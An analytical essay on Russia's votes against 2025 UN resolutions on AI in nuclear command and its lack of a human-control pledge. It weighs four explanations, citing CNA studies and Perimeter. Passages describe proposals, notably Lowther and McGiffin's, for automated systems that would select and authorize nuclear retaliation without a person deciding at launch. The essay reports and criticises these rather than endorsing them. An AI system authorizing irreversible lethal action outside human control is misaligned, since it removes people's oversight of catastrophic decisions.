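Until 2025 Russia was nearly alone among nuclear-armed states in opposing UN resolutions on autonomous weapons and military AI. India also opposed the first resolution on autonomous weapons, and North Korea was the only other nuclear-armed state to oppose the two resolutions of 2024. In 2025 the United States switched from supporting resolutions on both subjects to opposing them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reported that both countries opposed the general resolution on military AI and the new one on nuclear command.

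Mexico led the work on the nuclear resolution and sponsored the draft with Austria, El Salvador, Kazakhstan, Kiribati and Malta. Kazakhstan is a military ally of Russia, so Moscow could not dismiss the draft as a purely Western project. Mexico's delegate said that consultations had begun in July and that the text created no new body and cost nothing. The First Committee adopted the draft on 31 October by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, and the General Assembly adopted it on 1 December.

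About 69 percent of the states that took a position in December voted for the nuclear resolution, compared with 93 and 94 percent for the other two texts that year. Most of the difference came from abstentions rather than votes against. Japan, for example, abstained because it wanted a better balance between the risks of AI and its opportunities, according to *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025), a United Nations transcript of the explanations given after the committee's vote.

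None of the nine nuclear-armed states voted for the resolution in the UN General Assembly. Russia, Britain, France, Israel, North Korea and the United States voted against it, as did Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus*, a commentary from a Singapore research school, notes that China, India and Pakistan abstained.

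Three of the four states that have pledged human control voted against a resolution demanding it, and the fourth abstained. Russia also voted against it, but that is poor evidence that it wants machines to launch nuclear weapons, because France and Britain voted the same way despite their pledges. The three Western states explained their votes in a joint statement that France delivered, and they could point to their existing commitments. Russia had no such commitment to point to, so its explanation matters more than its vote.

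The resolution also applied to Russia differently than to the other nuclear-weapon states. It urges "those nuclear-weapon States that have not yet done so" to adopt and publish policies affirming human control. Five states count as nuclear-weapon states under the treaty, and the preamble credits all of them except Russia with an affirmation of some kind. Russia was therefore the only one of the five that had not declared the principle. The UN General Assembly also wanted national policies and doctrines that put human control into practice, and perhaps none of the five has published enough to satisfy that.

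### How Russia explained its opposition

Russia's representative explained the vote on 30 October 2025, the day before the committee acted, and asked other delegations to vote against the draft. The statement is in the United Nations' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025), an automatic transcript, so individual words may be wrong, although the argument is clear.

One Russian objection was that it was counterproductive to separate the nuclear uses of AI from the wider issue of strategic stability, the balance that leaves neither side a reason to strike first. Russia wanted the two discussed together, mainly among states with nuclear weapons, because the matter is extremely sensitive.

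This is a reasonable objection to negotiating the details of nuclear command among 193 governments, most of which have no nuclear forces and no access to the facts, but it is a much weaker reason for making no declaration. The 2022 pledge revealed no secrets and needed agreement only among the three governments that made it. China affirmed the principle with its main nuclear rival, in the kind of setting that Russia prefers.

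The objection also fits awkwardly with Vorontsov's complaint to the same committee three days earlier that a narrow circle was discussing military AI without most of the UN's members. On nuclear command, Russia itself wanted a narrow circle. The two positions are compatible if the subject's sensitivity justifies an exception, but in both cases Russia was asking for a forum where it would be present and hard to outvote. Vorontsov's preferred bodies, the Geneva expert group on autonomous weapons and the UN Disarmament Commission, work by consensus.

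Russia's other objection was that the draft came too early, because governments had no shared understanding of what artificial intelligence is or what human control means. In Russia's view, the sponsors were prejudging a larger debate on military AI that was still far from concluded. The representative argued that without agreed language, "any declarations or commitments in this field" would be speculative and open to many interpretations.

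If that argument is right, it counts equally against the Mexican draft, any pledge Russia might make by itself, and the pledges the other four have made. It is the closest thing in Russia's diplomatic record to an official reason for not making such a pledge.

The complaint about vagueness is partly justified, since even the existing pledges differ on how they apply to an automatic alarm or a silo that responds to a radio signal. Switzerland voted for the resolution but similarly criticized it for not addressing what is specific to ensuring human control in the nuclear field. It also abstained on the paragraph about the technical failings of AI, which it thought failed to distinguish general digital risks from those specific to AI. That paragraph received the least support of any part the Assembly voted on separately, passing by 104 votes to 7 with 47 abstentions.

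A government can promise that a person will decide without defining AI, because the promise would apply equally to a neural network, a rule-based program from the 1980s or a timer. The government needs only some idea of what counts as a human decision, and Russia could have supplied its own, as the other four did. Russia also tolerates vague terms elsewhere, such as "massed" launch in the Basic Principles.

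Russia's representative did not reject human control of nuclear weapons or claim that machines should have any part in a launch decision. The statement also did not describe how Russia's own system works, although saying that people already make these decisions would have conceded little and reduced the criticism. France and Britain have long had such a statement to cite.

### Human control in Russia's papers on military AI

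Russia has written a good deal about human control of weapons in general, mostly in the Geneva expert group that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. That treaty does not cover nuclear weapons. Vorontsov calls the group the best forum for military AI and says its discussions already go beyond autonomous weapons.

In its papers for the group, Russia has defined an autonomous weapon as an unmanned device, other than a munition, that carries out missions without an operator's involvement. A nuclear missile would fall outside that definition because it is a munition. A computer that orders launches from a staffed bunker would most likely fall outside it too. What Russia has accepted for autonomous weapons therefore does not apply to nuclear command.

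The Defence Ministry's 2022 concept covers the development and use of weapons systems that employ AI. It is broad enough to include nuclear weapons in principle, but Moscow has cited it mainly in the Geneva talks on conventional weapons, as proof that Russia takes responsibility for AI weapons seriously. A general concept cited in that setting does not amount to a commitment on nuclear weapons.

Russia had a better opportunity to address the subject in its 2025 submission to the Secretary-General. The Assembly had asked states for their views on military AI, with a focus on areas other than autonomous weapons, so nuclear command was within scope. Vorontsov told the First Committee that the submission sets out Russia's position in detail. His summary of that position, on 27 October 2025, runs to several pages and does not mention nuclear weapons.

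Vorontsov called human control over weapons with AI "an important limitation", but immediately added that states should choose the forms and methods of control for themselves and that "direct control should not be the only option". He saw no convincing grounds for new restrictions, since international humanitarian law already applies. He also claimed that such weapons can be more efficient and accurate than human operators.

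Part of the control he had in mind takes place before a weapon is used. He included limits on the person who plans an operation and creates the scenarios for using the weapon among those that already exist. Russia's papers in Geneva have also listed methods of control such as making the system reliable, restricting its targets, time and area of operation, and allowing an operator to intervene or switch it off.

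If Russia extended this idea of control to its nuclear forces, the result would be much weaker than the 2022 pledge. By the standard Vorontsov described, Moscow could claim human control over an automatic retaliation system that the leadership switches on only in a crisis, that fires only at targets chosen in advance, and that an officer can turn off. People would have planned the scenario, limited the time and kept a means of intervening, even if nobody was alive to approve the launch. Vorontsov was not discussing such a system, and there is no sign that he had one in mind. Quoting his phrase about an "important limitation" as a Russian promise on nuclear weapons misstates both its subject and its strength.

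His position also helps to reconcile Russia's two statements that week. On 27 October Russia supported human control as a principle, and on 30 October it opposed a commitment because nobody had agreed what human control means. If every state may choose its own form of control, a common commitment has little definite content, and Russia has no need to agree on one.

### The extent of Russia's silence

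Accounts of Russia's position often conflate three points: that it has made no pledge, that it has refused a text, and that some of its officials have described how the system works.

By the end of 2025, the Russian government had not pledged, alone or with others, to keep decisions on nuclear use under human control. This does not imply that it has decided to give that control to machines, since governments do not formally rule out everything they have no intention of doing.

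Russia's opposition to the resolution does not by itself show that it would refuse to pledge human control of nuclear weapons, since France, Britain and the United States have made such a pledge and also opposed the text. The opposition reveals more about Russia's position than the lack of a pledge does only because Russia's second objection was broad enough to rule out other declarations too.

Russian officials have described human involvement in nuclear command. Karakaev gave an assurance that the system for delivering launch orders is not automatic, and the warning service has said that its staff judge whether a launch is genuine. Each statement covers only one part of the system, and neither was a diplomatic commitment. Even if they accurately describe current practice, the government remains free to change it.

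Russia has thus been fairly open about who holds the authority to use nuclear weapons and about its general view of military AI. Its silence is narrower than the phrase "no pledge" suggests, and concerns these points:

- whether a person must decide at the moment of launch, or may decide in advance and leave the rest to equipment;
- whether people must check warning data before it reaches the president;
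- whether officers at a reserve command post may refuse to launch once its conditions are met;
- whether Moscow would keep AI out of any of these steps.

The American-Chinese formula would not settle any of these points clearly, and the 2022 formula would settle only some of them. France, Britain, the United States and China have also published little about how they divide the work between officers and machines. If Russia made a pledge in the words that China accepted, it would match China's diplomatic position, but outsiders would learn little more about Object 1335.

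Russia had two opportunities to address the issue in 2026. A Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference was scheduled for the spring, and the UN General Assembly had voted 104 to 8, with 44 abstentions, to put AI in nuclear command on the provisional agenda of its autumn session. It is unclear whether Russia revised its position at either meeting, so its silence is certain only up to December 2025.

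## How Western analysts read Russia's silence

Western analysts explain the missing Russian pledge in four ways. Some suspect Russia has automated retaliation or wants to keep the option. Others think Moscow is bargaining and dislikes rules written by its rivals, that a pledge would only repeat existing policy, or that Russia's arrangements for retaliating without its leaders make a pledge hard to word. These explanations overlap, and few writers commit to only one. Most of the Western literature is about how Russia might use AI in its nuclear forces, so much of the evidence for each explanation comes from work written for another purpose.

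### Silence as a sign of automation

The argument for this explanation is that Russia can automate retaliation, has a reason to do so, and would lose something by promising not to. Its command missiles can launch silo missiles without their crews, and Khalin claims that Object 1335 can retaliate automatically. Russian leaders have complained about decapitation strikes for decades.

Schwartz and Horowitz make the best argument about what Russia would lose by promising that a person would always decide whether to launch. They think a state might automate launch because it fears decapitation, because AI is making conventional war so fast that the state could be defeated before it reacts, or because it is already losing and wants its nuclear threats to work. They add that outsiders may find automation easier to believe of an autocracy known to distrust its own military. A government can benefit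 from that belief without building anything, so the promise would give up leverage whether or not Russia has an automated system.

However, Schwartz and Horowitz do not claim that Russia has automated its launch decision. They think most leaders are unlikely to do so, partly because politicians dislike giving up personal control. They also describe Perimeter as passing launch authority to a lower-level official, so the authority stays with a person.

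If this explanation is right, Russia should vote against any text that restricts automation, whoever drafts it. Its officials should either hint that the system can act alone or avoid assuring others that people are in control. Its forces should rehearse launches that need no crew after a simulated loss of the leadership.

Russia's votes fit this reading, but nobody has yet offered it a text in a forum it likes. Russian statements fit less well. Karakaev has said that the system for delivering orders is not automatic, and Medvedev's one reference to the Dead Hand was a joke that nominally denied its existence. Known command-missile exercises, such as the one in 1984, tested whether an order would reach another missile, not who would give it. Outsiders might not notice a rehearsal of an automatic mode, so the lack of public reports is weak evidence that none has taken place.

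The weight an analyst should give Russia's silence depends mostly on how strong Russia's other reasons for silence are. Suppose, using invented figures, that she starts with a 10 percent estimate that Russia has a working automatic mode, and thinks a Russia with such a mode would withhold a pledge 95 percent of the time. If a Russia without one would also withhold it 70 percent of the time, the silence raises her estimate only to 13 percent. If a Russia without one would withhold it just 20 percent of the time, her estimate rises to 35 percent.

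### How CNA came to expect AI in Russian nuclear command

Two studies by CNA, a US research organization, are among the most detailed Western work on the subject. The Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center commissioned the 2021 study, *Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in Russia*, according to a review by Hildebrandt (2021). The CNA researchers concluded that the Russian military considers AI and autonomy essential to the credibility of its nuclear deterrent.

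They reached this view mainly by reasoning from Russia's motives:

1. Russia has far fewer nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union had, and its analysts have a high, perhaps exaggerated, opinion of American precision weapons and missile defences.
2. They fear that an American first strike could leave Russia with too few missiles to get through those defences and cause unacceptable damage.
3. Better satellites could make this worse by finding Russia's road-mobile missiles, which the researchers considered the most survivable part of its force.
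4. Russia therefore wants earlier warning, faster decisions and weapons that evade defences, and AI could help with all three.

The researchers' evidence of what Russia was doing came from open sources, including articles in *Voennaya Mysl*, Stefanovich's essay on AI and nuclear weapons, and Russian press reports. Some of it was tentative. They wrote that the National Defence Management Centre in Moscow, which houses the military's supercomputers, "could" use AI to help analyse a crisis. They also cited a February 2021 TASS report about adding AI to the warning radars, but noted that no part of the upgraded system would "think" on its own.

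Samuel Bendett and his fellow researchers relied on a 2017 report by the Pentagon's Defense Intelligence Agency for their account of Perimeter. They believed the system was semi-automatic and included a human command unit, and inferred that Moscow preferred partial to full automation. In 2021 slides from CNA, Bendett also summed up Russia's approach to military AI as a drive for greater autonomy, but with a "human-in-the-loop".

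The press did not report all of these qualifications. Defense One's *Russia Is Accelerating Its Own Link-Everything Network* called the possible use of AI in nuclear command "perhaps most troubling" but did not mention Perimeter's human crew. It also highlighted a forecast that a Russian control system would one day assign missile strikes "without human intervention". That forecast was about battlefield rocket and missile units, so it is poor evidence about the strategic forces.

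The second study, *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut and colleagues, 2023), was for the State Department. It listed what the United States, Russia and China were doing with AI in their nuclear forces, and graded most entries with the probability terms that American intelligence agencies use. According to the study, Russia had "very likely" (80 to 95 percent probability) used "classic AI" to combine sensor data so that Perimeter could send launch orders.

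The entry's support for the idea that Russia has automated retaliation is weaker than it looks, because it rests on few sources. The team cited three: the 2021 CNA study, the Defense Intelligence Agency report, and the book on Russian nuclear forces that Podvig edited. The CNA study took its account of Perimeter from the agency, so those two are in effect one source.

"Classic AI" is a very broad term. McDonnell and colleagues applied it to the American equipment that automates the transmission of launch messages. They also rated it "almost certain" that Russia had automated the retargeting of its land-based missiles, citing Yarynich's 2003 book. In the system he described, people write the flight plans and choose which stored plan's number goes in the launch order. The missile's equipment then selects that plan within 10 to 15 seconds.

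The team's predictions were mostly modest. It expected Russia to use AI for early warning, analysis, missile defence and missile guidance. It noted that Russian military writers "adamantly maintain" that people should stay in the loop, particularly in nuclear operations, but thought questions remained about how Perimeter works.

For its workshops, the team also made a table imagining the three countries' forces around 2035. Only Russia's column included the use of AI to "conditionally delegate authority to release nuclear weapons". According to a note, the table was meant to start a discussion and was not a best guess about the future, but a reader who saw the column without the note could easily mistake it for a prediction.

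### Perimeter in the American debate

In August 2019, the American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin argued in *America Needs a "Dead Hand"* that the United States might need its own equivalent of Perimeter. They feared that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles would leave a president as little as six minutes to decide. They considered building forces that could absorb a first strike, striking first on intelligence of a coming attack, and threatening Russia and China with equally short warning to push them towards arms control. Their fourth option was an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved in advance for different attacks, and direct the forces.

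They based their picture of Perimeter on Yesin's 2018 interview and David Hoffman's book *The Dead Hand*, which they quoted as calling the system "ultrafast and automated" once the leadership had given the order. They acknowledged that their own system would go further, because it would assess the attack and select the response. They also wrote that AI was "no panacea" and that their main concern was the shrinking time for a decision, whichever solution the United States chose.

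The proposal got wide attention. *Strangelove redux* (Field, 2019), in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summarized it as giving AI control over the launch button. Air University, the US Air Force's professional school, republished the text as *America Needs a Dead Hand*. Republication shows some military interest in the idea but does not make it policy.

O'Brien (2019) replied within a month in *Whither Skynet?*. As McDonnell and colleagues summarize his argument, using AI to make the decision rather than just inform it would be a "recipe for disaster". A conventional war could destroy sensors and communications before any nuclear attack, so the AI might have to assess the situation with much of its data missing. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, then head of the Pentagon's AI centre, said that month that nuclear command and control was the one area where he would pause before using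 AI. Another specialist, Jaganath Sankaran, had earlier suggested using AI for nearly the opposite purpose, in a system that would give frightened officials reasons not to launch when they expected an attack.

In January 2021 three Russian colonels discussed the proposal in *Voennaya Mysl*, along with a study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute. They concluded that Russia would definitely need AI to support decisions on nuclear use by analysing the situation, but that the responsible officials would make the final decision. The CNA researchers pointed out that the colonels had not mentioned Shanahan's rejection of the idea, and cited the article as evidence of Russian interest in AI for nuclear command.

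An American account of the Soviet Perimeter system encouraged an American proposal. Russian officers discussed that proposal as part of the case for AI in Russia, and American researchers then cited those officers. This circular exchange is good evidence that writers on each side follow the other's work, but it produced no new information about Perimeter.

### Silence as diplomacy

The second explanation is that Moscow will not endorse a rule its rivals wrote, or make a promise without getting something in return. This has a basis in Russia's negotiating position before the invasion of Ukraine. McDonnell and colleagues recount that Russian officials wanted to discuss a "security equation" in strategic stability talks with the United States. In December 2021 General Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, said the equation covered all offensive and defensive weapons that affect strategic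 stability, as well as cyberspace, space and artificial intelligence.

Russia's main concern was probably American AI. The CNA team lists missile defences, satellites that track mobile missiles, swarms of drones that could destroy command posts, and reusable unmanned spacecraft. A pledge about launch decisions would restrain none of these. From Moscow's point of view, it would settle the one issue that worries Washington and leave the rest open. The war also stopped the talks, which were the obvious place for Russia to ask for something in return.

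China's behaviour makes it plausible that this argument also applies to the pledge, though McDonnell and colleagues did not apply it there. China affirmed human control with the United States two months after declining to endorse the Seoul summit's document, so it apparently objected more to the setting or wording than to the principle.

If this explanation is right, we would expect Russia to oppose texts from forums where others can outvote it, complain about procedure, and link AI to wider questions of strategic stability. We would expect it to cooperate more where it has a veto. The explanation leads to no particular prediction about exercises.

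Russia's votes and its October 2025 explanation fit very well, but its record in the talks among the five nuclear powers fits less well. While Russia coordinated those talks, it could have proposed its own wording in a small group that works by agreement. There is no public sign that it did.

If Russia were withholding a pledge on human control to use in bargaining, it would normally let the other side know what it wanted in return. Gerasimov's equation suggests what Russia might ask for, but no Russian official appears to have offered such a pledge in exchange for limits on American missile defence or anything else. The claim that Russia is deliberately holding the pledge back to bargain with therefore remains mostly inference, while its dislike of rivals' rules is well supported.

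### Silence because a pledge would add nothing

The third and most reassuring explanation is that Russia might reasonably see no need to promise to keep people in control, because it already does so. The Basic Principles reserve the decision on nuclear use to the president, the commander of the missile forces rejects the idea that AI will replace officers on duty, and most Russian writers on the subject want people to stay in control.

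The main Western support for this view is Saltini's 2023 finding that all five recognized nuclear powers stress human oversight. She also inferred from open sources that all five consider fully automated nuclear decisions unacceptable. This seems at first to conflict with Russia's refusal to say so formally.

Saltini compiled a table of five countries' views on five uses of AI, from early warning to secure communications, and separated official sources from experts. All of Russia's entries come from experts, whereas the other four countries have official sources for at least some uses. The table covers uses of AI, not human control, but it shows how little the Russian government had published on the whole subject. Saltini also called Russia's approach "even less transparent than China's" and wrote that the nature and extent of human control in Russia were still under debate.

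China offers a useful comparison. In the same study, Saltini noted that Chinese officials had not directly addressed AI in nuclear weapons or said whether people would stay in the loop. But scholars, policy experts and some military officers informally agreed that people should have the final say. A year later, Xi Jinping affirmed human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The experts' consensus was a better guide to the official position than the silence. This shows that silence does not necessarily conceal a plan to automate, though China is only one case and Russia's experts may have less influence.

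If a pledge would add nothing to its existing policy, Russia should have little reason to oppose one. It might abstain, or vote against a badly drafted text while pointing out that its policy already meets the requirement. Its officials would probably say readily that people decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and its exercises would probably show the president giving the order.

The exercises are consistent with this reading, since the Kremlin presents Putin as directing the large nuclear drills it publicizes. But these drills are staged partly for an audience, and they rehearse a scenario where the president is alive. Russia's explanation of its vote fits least well, because its representative called any commitment premature instead of citing the Basic Principles.

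The explanation is also weaker than it looks, because the Basic Principles do not require a person to act at the moment of launch. A pledge that did would add a new requirement, and it would matter most in the situation Perimeter was built for.

### Silence because a pledge is hard to define

The fourth explanation gives more weight to Russia's stated objection. If a reserve post launches on the authorization of a president who has since died, it is unclear whether the launch is under human control. Podvig's red-light comparison comes closest to this view, because it implies that a promise to keep a person in the loop could be true and still mean very little.

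McDonnell and colleagues imagine software that passes launch authority to the highest-ranking surviving official who can still reach the forces. A person would decide whether to launch, but the software would select that person, so people could reasonably disagree about whether this counts as human control.

The problem also appears in American writing. About five years after their first article, Lowther and McGiffin described their system in more detail in *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, published in War on the Rocks. A newly elected president would work through possible attacks with advisers and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would detect an attack and remind the president of the chosen response. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the nearest scenario and authorize the response itself. Several differently designed algorithms would have to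 interpret the sensor data the same way, and people would step in if the results differed.

The president could switch the system to automatic in a crisis and notify the adversary. Belyakov supported something very similar in 1985, but without the menu of responses. Yet the two Americans believe their design "avoids giving artificial intelligence decision-making authority", because the president would have made every choice beforehand. Most critics would call it an automatic launch system. Using several algorithms as a safeguard is also less reliable than it sounds if developers train them all on the same peacetime data, because they could all make the same mistake at once.

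If a problem of definition explains Russia's silence, Russian diplomats would object to vague terms, and officials would endorse human control in general but avoid promising that a person will act at the moment of launch. Exercises would also include reserve posts that launch on authority given earlier. Russia's diplomats did the first two in October 2025, so on those points this explanation fits the record better than any other. There is no good public evidence on how reserve posts train.

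The main difficulty for this explanation is that Britain made the pledge even though its prime ministers' letters to submarine commanders are also orders given in advance. The wording was easier for Britain because a commander has to open the letter and people on the submarine have to carry it out. Russia could say the same about its reserve posts if their officers always give the final order. A pledge would be hard to word only if Moscow wanted to keep open the possibility of a launch without a person giving that order, which would make the fourth explanation a version of the first.

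### The same signs in other nuclear states

Several facts that analysts cite against Russia are also true of other countries.

| Supposed sign of automation | Other countries it applies to |
|---|---|
| Voting against the 2025 resolution on AI in nuclear command | The United States, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea, and three countries without nuclear weapons |
| Making no pledge of human control | China, until November 2024 |
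| Having rockets that can broadcast launch orders | The United States, until 1991 |
| Using software to combine warning data | The United States, "definitely", according to McDonnell and colleagues |
| Having specialists who publicly support automatic retaliation | The United States, with Lowther and McGiffin |
| Describing a nuclear strike as automatic in an official text | North Korea, in its 2022 law |

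The vote is the least useful of these signs of automation, since Argentina and Burundi voted the same way as Russia and have no nuclear weapons. The lack of a pledge is somewhat better evidence, but it would have misled analysts about China if Xi's statement accurately describes Chinese practice.

Silence can also have causes specific to one country. Israel does not acknowledge having nuclear weapons, so it could hardly promise to keep them under human control. North Korea's silence is more worrying than Israel's or Russia's because its law provides for an automatic strike, though "automatic" probably does not mean that a machine would launch it. Russia's nearest equivalent is Khalin's claim in a veterans' newspaper.

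Schwartz and Horowitz propose a binding agreement among nuclear powers to prohibit automated launch, which each member would also write into its domestic law. They concede that compliance would be extremely hard, if not impossible, to verify. Inviting Russia to affirm human control in the words that China accepted would be a simpler offer for the United States to make, and might reveal more about Russia's motives. Russia could not object to the forum, and it could keep Perimeter if the system works as its veterans describe. Russia might still ask for something in return, which would support the bargaining explanation. If it flatly refused such weak wording and asked for nothing in return, that would be much better evidence that it wants to keep the option of automatic retaliation than any vote it has cast so far.
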